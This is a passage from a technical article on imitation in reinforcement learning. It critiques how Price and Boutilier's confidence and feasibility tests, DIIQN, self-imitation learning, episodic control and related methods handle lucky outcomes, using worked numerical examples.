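B's lower bound becomes 108 − 31 = 77, far below A's 105. The learner correctly rejects B, but it would also reject much better options. Suppose the mentor wins exactly half of its trials, which makes B's estimated value 110. With the correct standard deviation and c = 1, B passes the test after two trials, but with the formula it needs 242. Values can shift like this even when the task stays the same. With γ = 0.9, an extra reward of 10 in every state raises every value by 100 without changing the best policy.

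In their 2001 paper, Price and Boutilier call their variance a "conservative overestimate" and the resulting bounds crude, but good enough to suppress the mentor's influence where necessary. The variance is never too small if no state has a negative value. This condition holds in the 2003 experiments, where they describe the rewards as strictly positive. When values have both signs, the formula can give too small a variance. If B led to states worth 10 and −10, the correct standard deviation would again be 4, but the formula would give 2.8, making the bound less cautious than intended. Mixed signs can occur in one of the 2001 paper's experiments, which has a penalty of 0.2 for each step across a river and a reward of 1 on the far side.

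*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022), which concerns planning with a learned and uncertain model, handles unknown covariances by assuming they are as large as possible. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the standard deviation of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the standard deviations. For outcomes worth 10 and −10, this bound is 2 + 2 = 4, which equals the true standard deviation. For outcomes worth 120 and 100, the bound is 24 + 20 = 44, which is safe but even wider than Price and Boutilier's 31.

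For a Dirichlet distribution there is no need to guess, because the covariances have a known form. If p_t is the estimated probability of next state t and N is the total count, prior counts included, the exact variance before discounting is

(Σ_t p_t V(t)² − (Σ_t p_t V(t))²) / (N + 1)

For the shifted example, the variance is (11,760 − 11,664) / 6 = 16, so the standard deviation is 4. The calculation takes no more work than the original formula, and adding a constant to every value leaves the answer unchanged.

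### Uncertainty further along the path

The test also treats the values of the next states as exact, even though it accounts for the learner's uncertainty about where an action leads. Price and Boutilier acknowledge in a footnote that it should ideally account for the uncertainty of later states too.

The gap matters when the lucky outcomes occur one step after the state being evaluated. Suppose that B has passed the test after two wins in three, so the choice between A and B has a stored value of 12. In an earlier state, the learner has seen the mentor move towards that choice 300 times out of 300. The mentor model for the earlier state is therefore very reliable, and its lower bound is about 11.9, even though the 12 comes from only three trials. The learner will follow the mentor rather than take another route worth 9. If it had carried back B's standard deviation of 4 as well as its value,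 the lower bound would have been about 8, and the learner would have taken the other route.

*The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) describes a method that estimates the local uncertainty at each state and passes those estimates back to earlier states, using an equation much like the Bellman equation for values. A state's uncertainty then includes that of the states after it. Price and Boutilier's learner repeats only the value calculation, so each backup discards the uncertainty in the values it uses.

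### Does the learner still find the best policy?

Price and Boutilier argue that imitation does not change the long-run behaviour of the underlying method. If the learner keeps exploring at a suitable rate, it tries every action in every state infinitely often, and its own models approach the truth. The mentor model describes one of the learner's own actions, so in the long run it should have no more effect than another estimate of that action. They also say the confidence test ensures that the model with more samples eventually dominates if it is better.

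The argument works for states the mentor keeps visiting, because the mentor model becomes accurate there too. It fails for a state where the mentor gets lucky a few times and never returns. In the case of two wins in three, the mentor's lower bound stays at 8. Even if the learner tries its own actions many times, the lower bound of the best one settles near 5, below the mentor's 8, so the learner keeps storing 12.

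By then the learner has tried each of its own actions hundreds of times, enough to show that none is worth more than 5. The mentor's action must be one of these, so it can't be worth more than 5 either. The test doesn't use this evidence, because it compares the mentor only with the learner's best action, without checking which action the mentor could have taken.

With c = 1, the chance of such a permanent error is 2.8 per cent at a state like the one in the example. If there are a hundred such states, each with three trials, the chance of at least one permanent error is 94 per cent. With c = 2, only three wins out of three pass the test, and the chance of at least one error across the hundred states falls to about 10 per cent. The guarantee is therefore weaker than Price and Boutilier suggest. A learner with the test is likely to avoid a permanent error at any one state, but it may not avoid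 them at all states, and more time doesn't correct the ones it makes.

### The trap experiment

Price and Boutilier evaluated the confidence test in a 10 × 10 grid. The learner started in the top-left corner and had to reach a goal worth 1 in the bottom-right corner. Four cells in the middle of the grid were worth 5 each, but obstacles enclosed them. All agents could move only north, south, east and west, so none of them could reach these cells.

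The learner's prior did not reflect this. It gave every action an equal chance of leading to any of the eight neighbouring cells or of staying put, so a diagonal step onto an enclosed cell appeared to have a 1/9 chance. At the discount factor of 0.9 that Price and Boutilier used in their basic 10 × 10 grid, that chance alone makes a position next to an enclosed cell appear to be worth 0.5, slightly more than a certain arrival at the real goal in seven steps.

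Ordinary and imitating learners both soon find that none of their own actions reach the enclosed cells, but an imitating learner also has a model of the mentor's actions. Price and Boutilier sent the mentor around the outside of the obstacles, so the learner never saw it act next to the enclosed cells and had no observations to correct the model's prior there. The model could therefore still predict that the mentor was able to enter them.

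Price and Boutilier compared two imitating learners with an otherwise identical control learner that had no mentor, and averaged the results over ten runs. One imitating learner used c = 5, so by Chebyshev's inequality at least 96 per cent of any distribution lies within the interval. The other used c = 0, which switches the test off.

The learner without the test consistently got stuck in the middle of the grid, where its value estimates had formed lasting false peaks. The learner with the test was drawn to the same region but consistently escaped. Its estimates also formed false peaks, but these faded as it gained experience with its own actions. It reached the goal only slightly less often than the control.

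That is good evidence that the test can remove a false belief about a mentor. But this false belief came from the prior, not from a lucky or unlucky sample, because the mentor never visited the states in question. The task also made rejection fairly easy, because the learner was comparing a model with no observations against models it could improve at will. A mentor that had won two trials out of three next to a prize would have been harder to reject, as the running example shows. The experiment also compared only two settings, one very cautious and one with no caution.

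In another experiment, Price and Boutilier raised the share of moves that went astray from 10 to 40 per cent in a plain 10 × 10 grid and ran the imitating learner without the confidence test. Its advantage over the control shrank but did not disappear. This setup would not have exposed lucky samples, because the grid had a single reward and the mentor walked much the same path over and over, so the learner had long records for the states that mattered. The mentor took a random step about once in a hundred moves, which would have left short records elsewhere, but those places held nothing of value for a lucky step to reveal.

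### The benefit at stake

The confidence test is useful only if it preserves the advantages of imitation, since a learner could avoid every error about its mentor by ignoring the mentor. The largest speed-up came in a 25 × 25 maze with 286 obstacles. The solution was a winding path of 133 steps, with side branches up to 22 steps long, and 10 per cent of moves went astray. Even a perfect agent could reach the goal only about six times in 1,000 steps.

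The imitating learner needed about 20,000 steps to form reliable value estimates. The control needed about 200,000 and never reached the goal in the first 20,000. In 1999, Price and Boutilier had reported about 150,000 steps for the control in a maze with the same description, and the later article doesn't explain the change. Imitation was therefore between seven and ten times as fast, depending on which control figure is used.

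The final success rates are harder to compare. The imitating learner reached the optimal rate of six goals per 1,000 steps, while the control was reaching four by the time its estimates became reliable. Part of that gap arose because the control was still taking many random steps to explore, which the imitating learner had largely stopped doing. Price and Boutilier report that reducing the control's exploration sooner made it learn more slowly, so the mentor helped indirectly by making that much exploration unnecessary.

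Imitation can also lead to a better route. In another maze, a short cut ran between cells that returned any agent touching them to the start. Learners exploring at random rarely got through and settled for a longer route. The mentor used the short cut to travel between two other places. After watching it, the imitating learner took the short cut and almost doubled its rate of reaching the goal. An overcautious learner could lose this benefit, since the short cut looks dangerous to an agent that has only failed to get through it.

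Price and Boutilier used the confidence test in the 25 × 25 maze, but they say it did not play a significant role. The mentor left some side branches unexplored, so the learner had only a prior for what the mentor would do there. Unlike the trap, the maze had no rewards along the way to make those priors attractive. The learner still benefited from a good mentor with the test on, but the test had little to reject in this task.

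Leaving out the covariances may have helped here. With a discount factor of 0.98, neighbouring cells on a long path have almost the same value, for example 0.50 and 0.49. Suppose a move leads to the better cell with an estimated probability of 0.9, based on a total count of ten. The correct standard deviation of the move's value is about 0.0009, but the formula gives 0.063, about seventy times as much. At c = 5 the margin would be 0.32, far larger than any difference in value between neighbouring cells. The test then mostly compares how long and how consistent the two records are. Early in learning, the mentor has the better record along its own path, so the learner follows it there. Elsewhere the learner soon has the better record and relies on that instead.

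## Mentors with other abilities, and later imitating learners

The confidence test can't keep a learner from overestimating an option when the mentor has better abilities. If the mentor wins half of its attempts at option B, the test will accept a value of about 10 once the record is long, even if the learner would average only 2. Price and Boutilier noted in 2001 that confidence estimates play no role in this failure.

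The inflated value keeps drawing the learner back to the same state, where none of its actions produces the expected result. In the worst case, the learner gets stuck in a small part of the environment. To fix this, Price and Boutilier add a second test, which checks whether the learner has any action that matches the mentor's.

### The feasibility test

Before it uses the mentor's entry in a state s, the learner compares the mentor's outcomes with those of each of its own actions. For every action a and every possible next state t, it computes

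z = |Pr_o(s, a, t) − Pr_m(s, t)| / (standard deviation of the difference)

If z exceeds a critical value Z for at least one next state, the learner classifies action a as different from the mentor's. If all its actions differ from the mentor's, it treats the mentor's action as infeasible and returns to the ordinary Bellman backup in that state.

An action with r possible next states requires r comparisons, and each could go wrong by chance. The Bonferroni correction limits the error probability of each comparison to α/r, which keeps the probability of at least one error to at most α. This holds even if the comparisons depend on one another, as they do here because the next-state probabilities must add up to 1.

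Price and Boutilier take the critical value from Chebyshev's inequality. Setting its bound of 1/Z² equal to the α/r allowed for each comparison gives Z = √(r/α). With α = 0.05, Z is 6.3 for two possible next states and 13.4 for nine, as in a grid where a move might end in any of the eight neighbouring cells or go nowhere. The equation in the 2003 article, 2α = 1 − 1/Z², is probably a misprint, because it gives Z = 1.05 for a single comparison at α = 0.05, and a smaller α would make the test less strict.

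In the example, each agent starts with prior counts of one win and one loss, and the mentor wins 150 of its 300 attempts. If the learner tries B 30 times and wins three, z is 5.8, so the learner still acts as if it can match the mentor. After four wins in 40, z is 6.7 and the learner rejects the mentor's entry. With a bell curve, the critical value would be 2.2, and z would exceed it after one win in ten attempts. Chebyshev's inequality therefore protects against unusual distributions, but the learner makes about 30 extra attempts at a bad option.

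Those figures use the correct standard deviation for a difference between two independent estimates, whose variance is the sum of the two variances. Price and Boutilier's formula instead averages the variances, weighted by how often each agent reached the next state. The average is too small, and the mentor's long record can dominate it. Suppose the learner can win half the time, like the mentor, but wins only one of its first six attempts. The correct z is 1.7, but their formula gives 7.6, so the learner rejects an action that it could have matched. Five wins in six have the same effect. After six attempts, the learner wrongly rejects the action 22 per cent of the time, although α is 5 per cent.

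Price and Boutilier limit such mistakes by requiring a minimum number of samples before the learner tests whether an action is feasible. Until it has them, the learner assumes that it can do whatever the mentor does. They call this assumption self-correcting, because an inflated value attracts the learner to the state where it can collect the samples. A wrong finding of infeasibility is permanent, because the learner stores it and doesn't repeat the test.

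The feasibility test does little to guard against short, lucky records. If the mentor wins two of three attempts at B and never returns, while the learner wins 30 of 300, the correct z is only 2.5. Three observations are too few to show that the two actions differ, so the learner keeps the inflated entry.

### Repairing a broken path

If the learner ignores a mentor in a state where it finds the mentor's action infeasible, it can lose much of what it gained by watching. Suppose the mentor moves reliably from one grid cell to another that is worth 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. Counting the mentor's move as an option makes the first cell worth 9. If the learner has hardly explored there, its own models still give each of nine cells an equal chance of coming next. If the other eight are worth nothing, ignoring the mentor lowers the first cell's value to 0.9 × 10/9 = 1. The cells leading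 to it lose value too, and the learner stops exploring in that direction, even if it could have reached the valuable cell in two moves.

The drop is much smaller if the learner already knows a detour, which Price and Boutilier call a bridge. Their method, k-step repair, looks for one before it discards the mentor's guidance:

1. The learner searches its own model for a route of at most k steps that leads, with high enough probability, to a later point on the mentor's path. If it finds one, it drops the mentor's entry, because value can now reach the state along the detour.
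2. If it finds none, it keeps the mentor's entry for the time being and explores with a random walk of k² steps, which on average ends about k steps away.
3. It repeats the walk on later visits. After n failed attempts, it marks the state as irreparable and drops the mentor's entry permanently.

The learner thus keeps a value already identified as unsupported, because that value leads it back to search. This overestimation is deliberate, and n limits how long it lasts.

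For a grid with eight neighbours per cell and little noise, Price and Boutilier suggest n > 8k − 4, based on the number of walks needed to cover the edge of a rectangle k steps away. With k = 3 the threshold is 20, and their first experiment used n = 20, which does not exceed it. Twenty walks of nine steps add up to 180 steps in each state that turns out to be irreparable.

Even that many walks may miss a bridge. A square reaching three steps in every direction has 24 cells on its edge. If each walk ended on one of them at random, 20 walks would have a 57 per cent chance of reaching a particular cell. Raising n improves the odds, but Price and Boutilier warn that a very large n can make an imitating learner perform worse than one without a mentor, because it spends longer stuck near each infeasible action.

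### Experiments with mismatched moves

Price and Boutilier first tested feasibility in an empty 10 × 10 grid. The mentor could move north, south, east and west, while the learners could move north, south, north-east and south-west. A learner can replace a step east with a step north-east and a step south, so its shortest route from the top-left to the bottom-right corner takes 27 moves, compared with the mentor's 18. Five per cent of actions did not have the intended effect, k was 3 and n was 20.

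In results averaged over ten runs, the imitating learner with the feasibility test reached its best possible goal rate much sooner than a control learner without a mentor. The imitating learner without the test had some early success but often got stuck trying to copy moves it could not make. It still reached the goal occasionally, partly because random moves freed it, but the control overtook it in the long run.

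The test also worked when the agents had the same moves but obstacles on the mentor's path blocked only the learners. In the hardest version, obstacles covered all but two of the states the mentor visited. The learner with the test found a route parallel to the blocked one, but did only marginally better than the control. The learner without the test stayed around a doorway, because the value carried back along the mentor's path kept making it try to move into a wall.

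None of these tasks required repair. Price and Boutilier therefore placed a river three steps wide between the start and a goal worth 1, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step in the water. The mentor crossed by moving east, a move the learners could not make. Crossing was worthwhile, since the penalties for three steps totaled 0.6, but a learner that explored at random incurred penalties long before it found the goal.

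Both imitating learners followed the mentor's guidance into the river and lost reward at first. The learner without repair eventually found the eastward move infeasible and then avoided the river, so it had no chance of reaching the goal. The learner with repair continued its random walks in the river, still losing reward, until it found a bridge and quickly learned the best route. The control learner found the goal only once in ten runs.

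The river example shows that a learner can lose the whole benefit of imitation by dropping a mentor's guidance too early. The example suits repair unusually well, because a bridge existed within three steps and the temporary losses were small compared with the value of the goal. Without a bridge, persisting would only have added to the losses. Price and Boutilier say they chose the problems to demonstrate the need for both techniques.

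Where the mentor and learner differ matters as well as how often. Price and Boutilier define "fracture" as the average distance from a state where the two agents' best actions differ to the nearest state where they agree. They compared four mazes in which the agents had different penalties, so that each preferred its own side of a series of loops. At one exploration setting, the learner found its best policy in nine of ten runs with a fracture of 1.7, but in only three of ten with a fracture of 3.5 or 6.0. With more exploration, it succeeded in all ten runs at both of the higher fractures. Long stretches of disagreement therefore require more independent exploration, so a mentor saves less time.

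### Pooling the two records

With the tests above, the learner chooses between the mentor's record and its own. In *A Bayesian Approach to Imitation in Reinforcement Learning*, Price and Boutilier instead let the learner combine prior knowledge, its own experience and what it infers from watching the mentor. They designed this model to work with Bayesian exploration methods, which use the learner's uncertainty to decide what to try.

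With Dirichlet distributions, if the learner knew which action the mentor had taken, it could pool the evidence by adding the mentor's counts to its own counts for that action. But it sees only the resulting states, so it has to infer the action first. It uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the actions that best explain the mentor's moves, given what it already believes. In the running example the inference is easy, because only option B leads to the states worth 20 and 0.

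Pooling the mentor's and learner's records can remove the permanent error that the confidence test leaves. Suppose again that the mentor wins two of three attempts while the learner wins 30 of 300. With prior counts of one each, the pooled record has 33 wins and 272 losses, so B's estimated value is 2.2. Under the confidence test, the mentor's short record would keep that estimate at 12 however often the learner tried B.

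With a single pooled record, the learner also no longer needs the constant c to choose between records, but pooling doesn't replace the caution that c provides. Before the learner has tried B, two wins in three still give a pooled value of 12, so a learner that goes by the average will choose B over A. With pooling, though, its own attempts correct the estimate.

However, simple pooling makes differences in ability harder to detect. If a stronger mentor wins 150 of 300 attempts and the learner wins 30 of 300, the pooled value is 6.0, so the learner still prefers B to A. The learner would need about 500 attempts in total to bring the estimate below 5. Separate records would reveal the mismatch much sooner, as the feasibility test does after 40 attempts.

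### Imitation with neural networks

All these learners count visits to individual states, which doesn't work when states are images or continuous measurements that rarely repeat. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) instead uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, so experience in one state affects the estimates in similar states. Chrysomallis, Troullinos and colleagues adapted implicit imitation to DQNs in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Imitation for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2023) and called the result the Deep Implicit Imitation Q-Network (DIIQN).

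DIIQN starts with a recording of the mentor's state transitions, without actions or rewards. Whenever the learner acts, it compares its transition with each recorded one. If its transition is the closest match so far, it labels the recorded transition with the action it just took. It then looks for recorded states similar to its current state and stores one of the mentor's transitions alongside its own.

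The network can learn from either transition. At each update, the 2023 version compares both value estimates with the estimate from the previous update and uses the transition whose estimate has changed less. Chrysomallis and colleagues reason that small changes make learning more stable. The rule does not account for how many observations support an estimate, so it cannot replace a confidence test.

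The learner's task was to drive on a simulated highway without lanes, among 100 other vehicles. Chrysomallis and colleagues considered the task solved at a reward of 605 per episode. On average over 30 runs, learners with an expert mentor reached this level after 120 episodes, while a DQN without a mentor needed 370. Learners with a weaker mentor, whose average reward was about 500, needed 180 episodes and outperformed the mentor. These results don't show whether the learners overvalued the mentor's behaviour during training.

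### A confidence weight without a confidence level

A later version replaces the either-or choice with a weight. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the error on the mentor's transition by a weight Φ between 0 and 1, multiply the error on the learner's transition by 1 − Φ, and train the network on the sum. They compute the weight as

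Φ = min(D × w, ε)

D = sigmoid(β × [Q(mentor's action) − Q(learner's action)])

w = log(1 + u) / log(1 + u_max)

ε = 1 − err / err_max

Q is the network's value estimate for an action in the mentor's recorded state. The sigmoid function turns the difference between two such estimates into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply that number changes with the difference. The count u is how often the network has trained on that region, up to a maximum of u_max. The distance between the mentor's transition and the learner's closest match is err, and err_max is the largest possible distance.

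This weight is a heuristic that doesn't guarantee, with any stated probability, that the mentor's action is worth at least a given amount. Luck can also push parts of the weight in the wrong direction. In the running example, one win in three gives B an estimated value of 6.67, against 5 for A. With β = 1, D is then 0.84, whereas B's true value of 2 would give 0.05. The inflated estimate therefore increases the mentor's influence. A lower confidence bound would first subtract a margin from the estimate.

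The count u is also a poor measure of sample size, because it goes up whenever the network trains on the same recording again. A thousand updates on one lucky transition contain far less information than updates on a thousand separate transitions from the same region, but they raise w just as much. Because the formula is logarithmic, w also rises quickly at first. With the u_max of 150,000 that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis used for the main game experiments, w reaches one half after 386 updates.

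Chance can also distort the last factor. Suppose the mentor opens a door with a key, and the learner kicks the door, which works one time in twenty. The first successful kick can look exactly like the mentor's transition, so the learner labels the mentor's transition "kick" with an error of zero. DIIQN replaces a label only when it finds a smaller error, so this label stays, with ε at its maximum. Price and Boutilier's learner is better protected because it compares the whole distribution of outcomes, in which most kicks fail.

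The mentor's update can also contain the wrong reward. The recording has no rewards, so DIIQN uses the reward the learner has just received in a similar state, even if the learner took a different action. Price and Boutilier avoid this problem by assuming the learner knows the reward of every state in advance.

Despite these weaknesses, the method did well in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games that sometimes repeat the previous action instead of taking the chosen one. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis recorded deliberately mediocre mentors and trained each learner for 5 million steps. Over ten runs per game, DIIQN's returns were 24 to 130 per cent higher than an ordinary DQN's in four of the five games. The two performed about the same in Freeway, which a DQN learns easily without help.

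DIIQN also beat three other methods that learn from observed states, none of which surpassed the mentor. That comparison is weaker evidence about the confidence weight, because DIIQN could learn from the games' real rewards, while the other methods were designed to reproduce the mentor's behaviour.

In Space Invaders, Φ rose for the first 1.5 million steps, levelled off for about a million, and then fell almost to zero. So the learner relied less on the mentor as it improved, which limits the lasting harm from a bad recording. A u_max of 100,000 gave slightly higher final rewards than 150,000 or 225,000, but the results varied much more between runs. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis attribute the variation to relying on the value estimates too early and recommend the higher settings.

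The learner also did better with more data and more relevant data. With a mentor that scored 95, it scored 115 using 15,000 recorded transitions, 170 using 30,000 and 186 using 100,000. Raising the required similarity between the learner's state and the mentor's from 85 to 97 per cent improved the score from 126 to 186. These experiments measured only returns, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from less overestimation and how much from the general benefit of more guidance.

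### Bridges in the neural-network learner

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also extended DIIQN to mentors with different actions. They describe this problem as previously unaddressed in implicit imitation, but Price and Boutilier had published their feasibility test and k-step repair for it more than twenty years earlier. The extension adds a way to do something similar with a neural network and a fixed recording.

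It treats a mentor's transition as infeasible if the learner has found no close match for it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis acknowledge that this rule can't distinguish a move the learner can't make from one it hasn't tried yet. But a mistake is easier to correct than under Price and Boutilier's test, because the learner reclassifies the transition when it finds a better match.

When the learner can't make one of the mentor's transitions, it searches its stored experience for a bridge to a later point in the mentor's recording. The network then trains on the first step of the bridge instead of the mentor's step. In one of the two test mazes, the search covered up to four of the learner's steps and three of the mentor's.

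In a 30 × 30 maze where the agents had some actions in common, the extended learner reached the best performance after 43,000 steps, compared with 90,000 for plain DIIQN and 121,000 for DQN. In a second maze, where a rolling ball responded to forces and the agents' only common action was to do nothing, the extended learner achieved a reward of 0.95 after 211,000 steps. Plain DIIQN and DQN performed almost identically, reaching 0.83 after about 300,000 steps, so the recording did not help without bridges.

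Lucky outcomes can also mislead the search for bridges. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis drop ε from the weight for bridges, reasoning that the learner knows which action it took. But a transition that happened once may be very unlikely to happen again. The learner also replaces a bridge only with a shorter one, so in a stochastic environment it would tend to keep shortcuts that worked by luck. Price and Boutilier's search is safer here because it requires the route to succeed with high enough probability. The two mazes test this risk only weakly, since Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis mention no random moves in either.

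### Confidence in what the mentor would do

When a learner can see the mentor's actions, it can measure a different kind of uncertainty, about which action the mentor would take in a given state. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Confidence-Based Demonstrations* (2017), Wang and Taylor trained a classifier to predict that action. Their learner follows the prediction only if the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise takes a default action. They called the method CHAT, short for confidence-based human-agent transfer. The original human-agent transfer method, HAT, follows every prediction, however uncertain.

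Wang and Taylor tried three measures of confidence. The first was based on how well a state fitted a bell-shaped distribution of the states where the mentor had taken each action. The second was based on the output probabilities of a neural network. The third used a decision tree, which sorts states into groups by a series of simple rules, and was the share of demonstrated actions that the tree predicted correctly in each group. The learner consults the classifier with a probability that decays over time, so it gradually relies more on its own value estimates.

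In tests on a version of the game Mario, CHAT used 20 episodes from a human player, about 15 minutes of play. Over ten trials, all three versions of CHAT outperformed both HAT and a learner without demonstrations. The bell-curve version also started significantly better than HAT. None of the learners reached the human's average score in the training time allowed.

In Keepaway, a simulated football game in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents, the bell-curve version again improved on HAT. It helped even when the demonstrations came from a novice, who held the ball for an average of 7.45 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for a better player. Wang and Taylor attribute this to CHAT giving less weight to actions that the classifier predicts with low confidence.

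When Wang and Taylor tested the classifier on a trained agent with a fixed policy, a low threshold let through many predictions that differed from the agent's actual choices, while a high one made the predictions more accurate but left very few to follow.

None of this measures whether the mentor's action is good. If a mentor takes option B on all 300 occasions, the classifier's confidence in B should be high, even if only 30 of those attempts pay off. The learner would then copy a choice worth 2 instead of taking A, until its own value estimates took over. Confidence may also be low only because the mentor switches between equally good actions. One of the Keepaway players deliberately varied their choices, and a decision tree trained on that player's demonstrations was larger but less accurate.

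## Learning only from successful episodes

Wang and Taylor's classifier does not use rewards. Other learners imitate only successful episodes, which biases their data toward lucky outcomes. Training only on successes is popular because it is simple. The learner collects many attempts, discards the failures, and trains a policy to imitate the rest.

Consider a mentor that picks A and B equally often. Only B ever earns 20, so a learner that imitates the episodes that earned 20 always picks B. It earns 2 on average, less than the 5 it would get from A and less than the 3.5 it would get by copying all the mentor's choices. Other selection rules give different results:

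| Episodes the learner imitates | How often it picks B | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 3.50 |
| Those that earned 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| Those that earned at least 5 | 9% | 4.73 |
| Each with a probability proportional to its payoff | 29% | 4.14 |

The threshold of 5 works well because A always reaches it. If A's reward were 4.99, the same threshold would exclude A and the learner would always pick B. Keeping episodes in proportion to their rewards needs no threshold and, with enough data, cannot lower the average reward in a choice like this one, but it improves the policy slowly.

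### What imitating successes guarantees

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out what a learner gains by imitating successes. By Bayes' rule, it chooses action a in state s with probability

π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Here π₀ is the policy that produced the episodes, Q(s, a) is the chance of success after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the chance of success from state s, averaged over the actions π₀ takes there. The learner therefore favours actions that succeed more often than average. Russo proved that this can't lower the success rate. For a single decision, the relative improvement equals the variance of Q(s, a) across π₀'s actions, divided by V(s)².

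If success means earning 20, the learner in the running example doubles its success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, as the formula predicts. Its average earnings, however, fall from 3.5 to 2. The theorem holds, but the chance of earning 20 is a poor substitute for the value of the choice. Russo warns that defining success by a return threshold carries this risk. If every outcome is either a success or a failure, the success rate is the value, and the theorem's guarantee is more useful.

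Even then, the gain may be tiny. In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5 per cent of the time and the other 50.5 per cent. Imitating the successes of a policy that picks each equally often raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent, only 1 per cent of the possible improvement. Both options succeed mostly by chance, so a success is only weak evidence of which option is better.

The guarantee also assumes that the learner knows the exact share of successes that came from each action. With few successes, it can misestimate these shares and do worse than the original policy. In long tasks, successful episodes also include lucky events along the way. The learner can copy the actions but, as Russo puts it, "cannot re-create the luck", so it may reach states that rarely appear in its training data.

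### Self-imitation learning

A learner can also serve as its own mentor. Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, added this idea to actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) alongside a value estimate (the critic). The learner stores its past episodes and calculates the discounted return R that followed each action. It then trains on two losses, quantities that training tries to make small:

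L_policy = −log π(a|s) × (R − V(s))₊

L_value = ½ × ((R − V(s))₊)²

The symbol (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If the return was higher than the estimated value V(s), the first loss makes the past action more likely and the second raises the value estimate. If the return was lower, neither loss has any effect.

This makes sense in a deterministic environment. If the learner once earned R from a state, it could earn R again by repeating the same actions. The best achievable value from that state is therefore at least R, and any lower estimate of it must be wrong.

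In a stochastic environment, only a policy's average return provides a lower bound on the optimal value. A single win at B returns 20, but B is worth 2 on average and the best choice is worth 5. In their derivation, Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they justify using a single return "when the environment is deterministic".

Suppose the learner picks A and B equally often and correctly values the state at 3.5. Each episode with A earns 1.5 more than that, and each win at B earns 16.5 more. Since wins at B make up one in twenty episodes, the average weight on imitating A is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and the average weight on imitating B is 0.05 × 16.5 = 0.825, so the update favours B. If the losses at B also counted, B's average weight would be −0.75 and the learner would move towards A.

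Oh and colleagues also replay the best episodes more often. If the learner draws episodes in proportion to how far their returns exceed the value estimate, wins at B make up 52 per cent of the replayed episodes and get about twelve times as much total weight as A. Oh and colleagues used a softer version of this rule in their Atari experiments, but it would still favour B.

The value loss can worsen the problem because it can raise the estimate but never lower it. Once V(s) exceeds 5, the learner stops imitating A. Ordinary updates on fresh experience bring the estimate back down, and Oh and colleagues gave their value loss a weight of only 0.01 in the Atari experiments. How far the estimate rises depends on the relative strength of the two kinds of update.

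### Lucky discoveries and lucky outcomes

In the original tests on 49 Atari games, self-imitation raised the median score from 96.1 to 138.7 per cent of human performance and improved on the ordinary actor-critic method in 35 games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the ordinary method sometimes picked up a key by chance but did not do so consistently. The self-imitating learner quickly learned to repeat this and could then explore beyond the door the key opened.

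That kind of luck comes from the learner happening to try a good sequence of actions, which it could repeat. It can't choose to repeat a win at B, because that luck came from the environment. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, point out that Atari games and the standard simulated movement tasks are deterministic or nearly so. Oh and colleagues used both, so their results provide little evidence about whether self-imitation works in noisy environments.

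Even in these tests, the self-imitating learner sometimes scored lower than the ordinary method. It scored 311 to the ordinary method's 399 in James Bond, and 31,309 to 57,372 in Star Gunner. Oh and colleagues attribute such results to excessive exploitation early in training. They found that making fewer self-imitation updates, or giving them less weight later in training, fixed the problem.

Tang (2020), in *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning*, addresses chance more directly. He notes that replacing an average return with a single observed return introduces bias, especially when the environment or the policy makes returns vary widely. His version uses the rewards from only the first n steps and then adds the learned value of the state and action reached:

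r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

Tang expects this to partly reduce the bias. It should help if the lucky event happens after step n, because a learned average then replaces the lucky reward. It doesn't help with option B, whose reward comes immediately.

Later work extends self-imitation but still relies on good past results. *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) applies the same losses to episodes from another agent. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) uses self-imitation to train language-model agents and finds that it can cause entropy collapse, in which the agent's choices lose their variety. *Repetition as Reinforcement* (2026) has the learner repeat whole successful episodes. In a stochastic environment, repeating an episode could reveal that its success was lucky, but only if the learner also takes failed repeats into account.

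### Remembering only the best result

Episodic control takes self-imitation to an extreme. The learner keeps a table with an entry for each action in each state and stores the highest return it has ever obtained there. As *Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out the rule, a new return G changes the entry to

Q(s, a) ← max{G, Q(s, a)}

The stored value can never fall. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016), which scaled the method up to complex tasks, states that this makes the method unsuitable for rational choice in stochastic environments. The chance that the table holds a 20 for option B is 10 per cent after one trial, 52 per cent after seven and 90 per cent after 22. More experience therefore makes the error more likely, whereas a plain average would move towards the true mean of 2.

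*Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (2021) tested episodic control on a randomized version of Cart Pole, a task in which the learner balances a pole on a moving cart. Episodic control learned quickly but could not solve the task because it was too optimistic. A Deep Q-Network learned more slowly but made progress.

*Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?* (2017) argues that a learner in a stochastic environment has to average outcomes in some way. It can average over episodes, update its estimates in small steps, or estimate transition probabilities from counts. Price and Boutilier's learner uses counts, so if the mentor later loses, the learner's estimate of B falls.

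### Asking a sequence model for a high return

Another group of methods keeps all the episodes and labels each with its return. Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known one, the Decision Transformer, in 2021. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each action from the events before it and the return that followed it. Given a high target return, the trained model produces the actions that usually accompanied such a return in the data.

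In the running example, the model picks A when asked for 5, but when asked for 20 it picks B every time, just as if it had trained only on the wins. It can therefore make the right choice only if the user already knows that 5 is the best achievable average.

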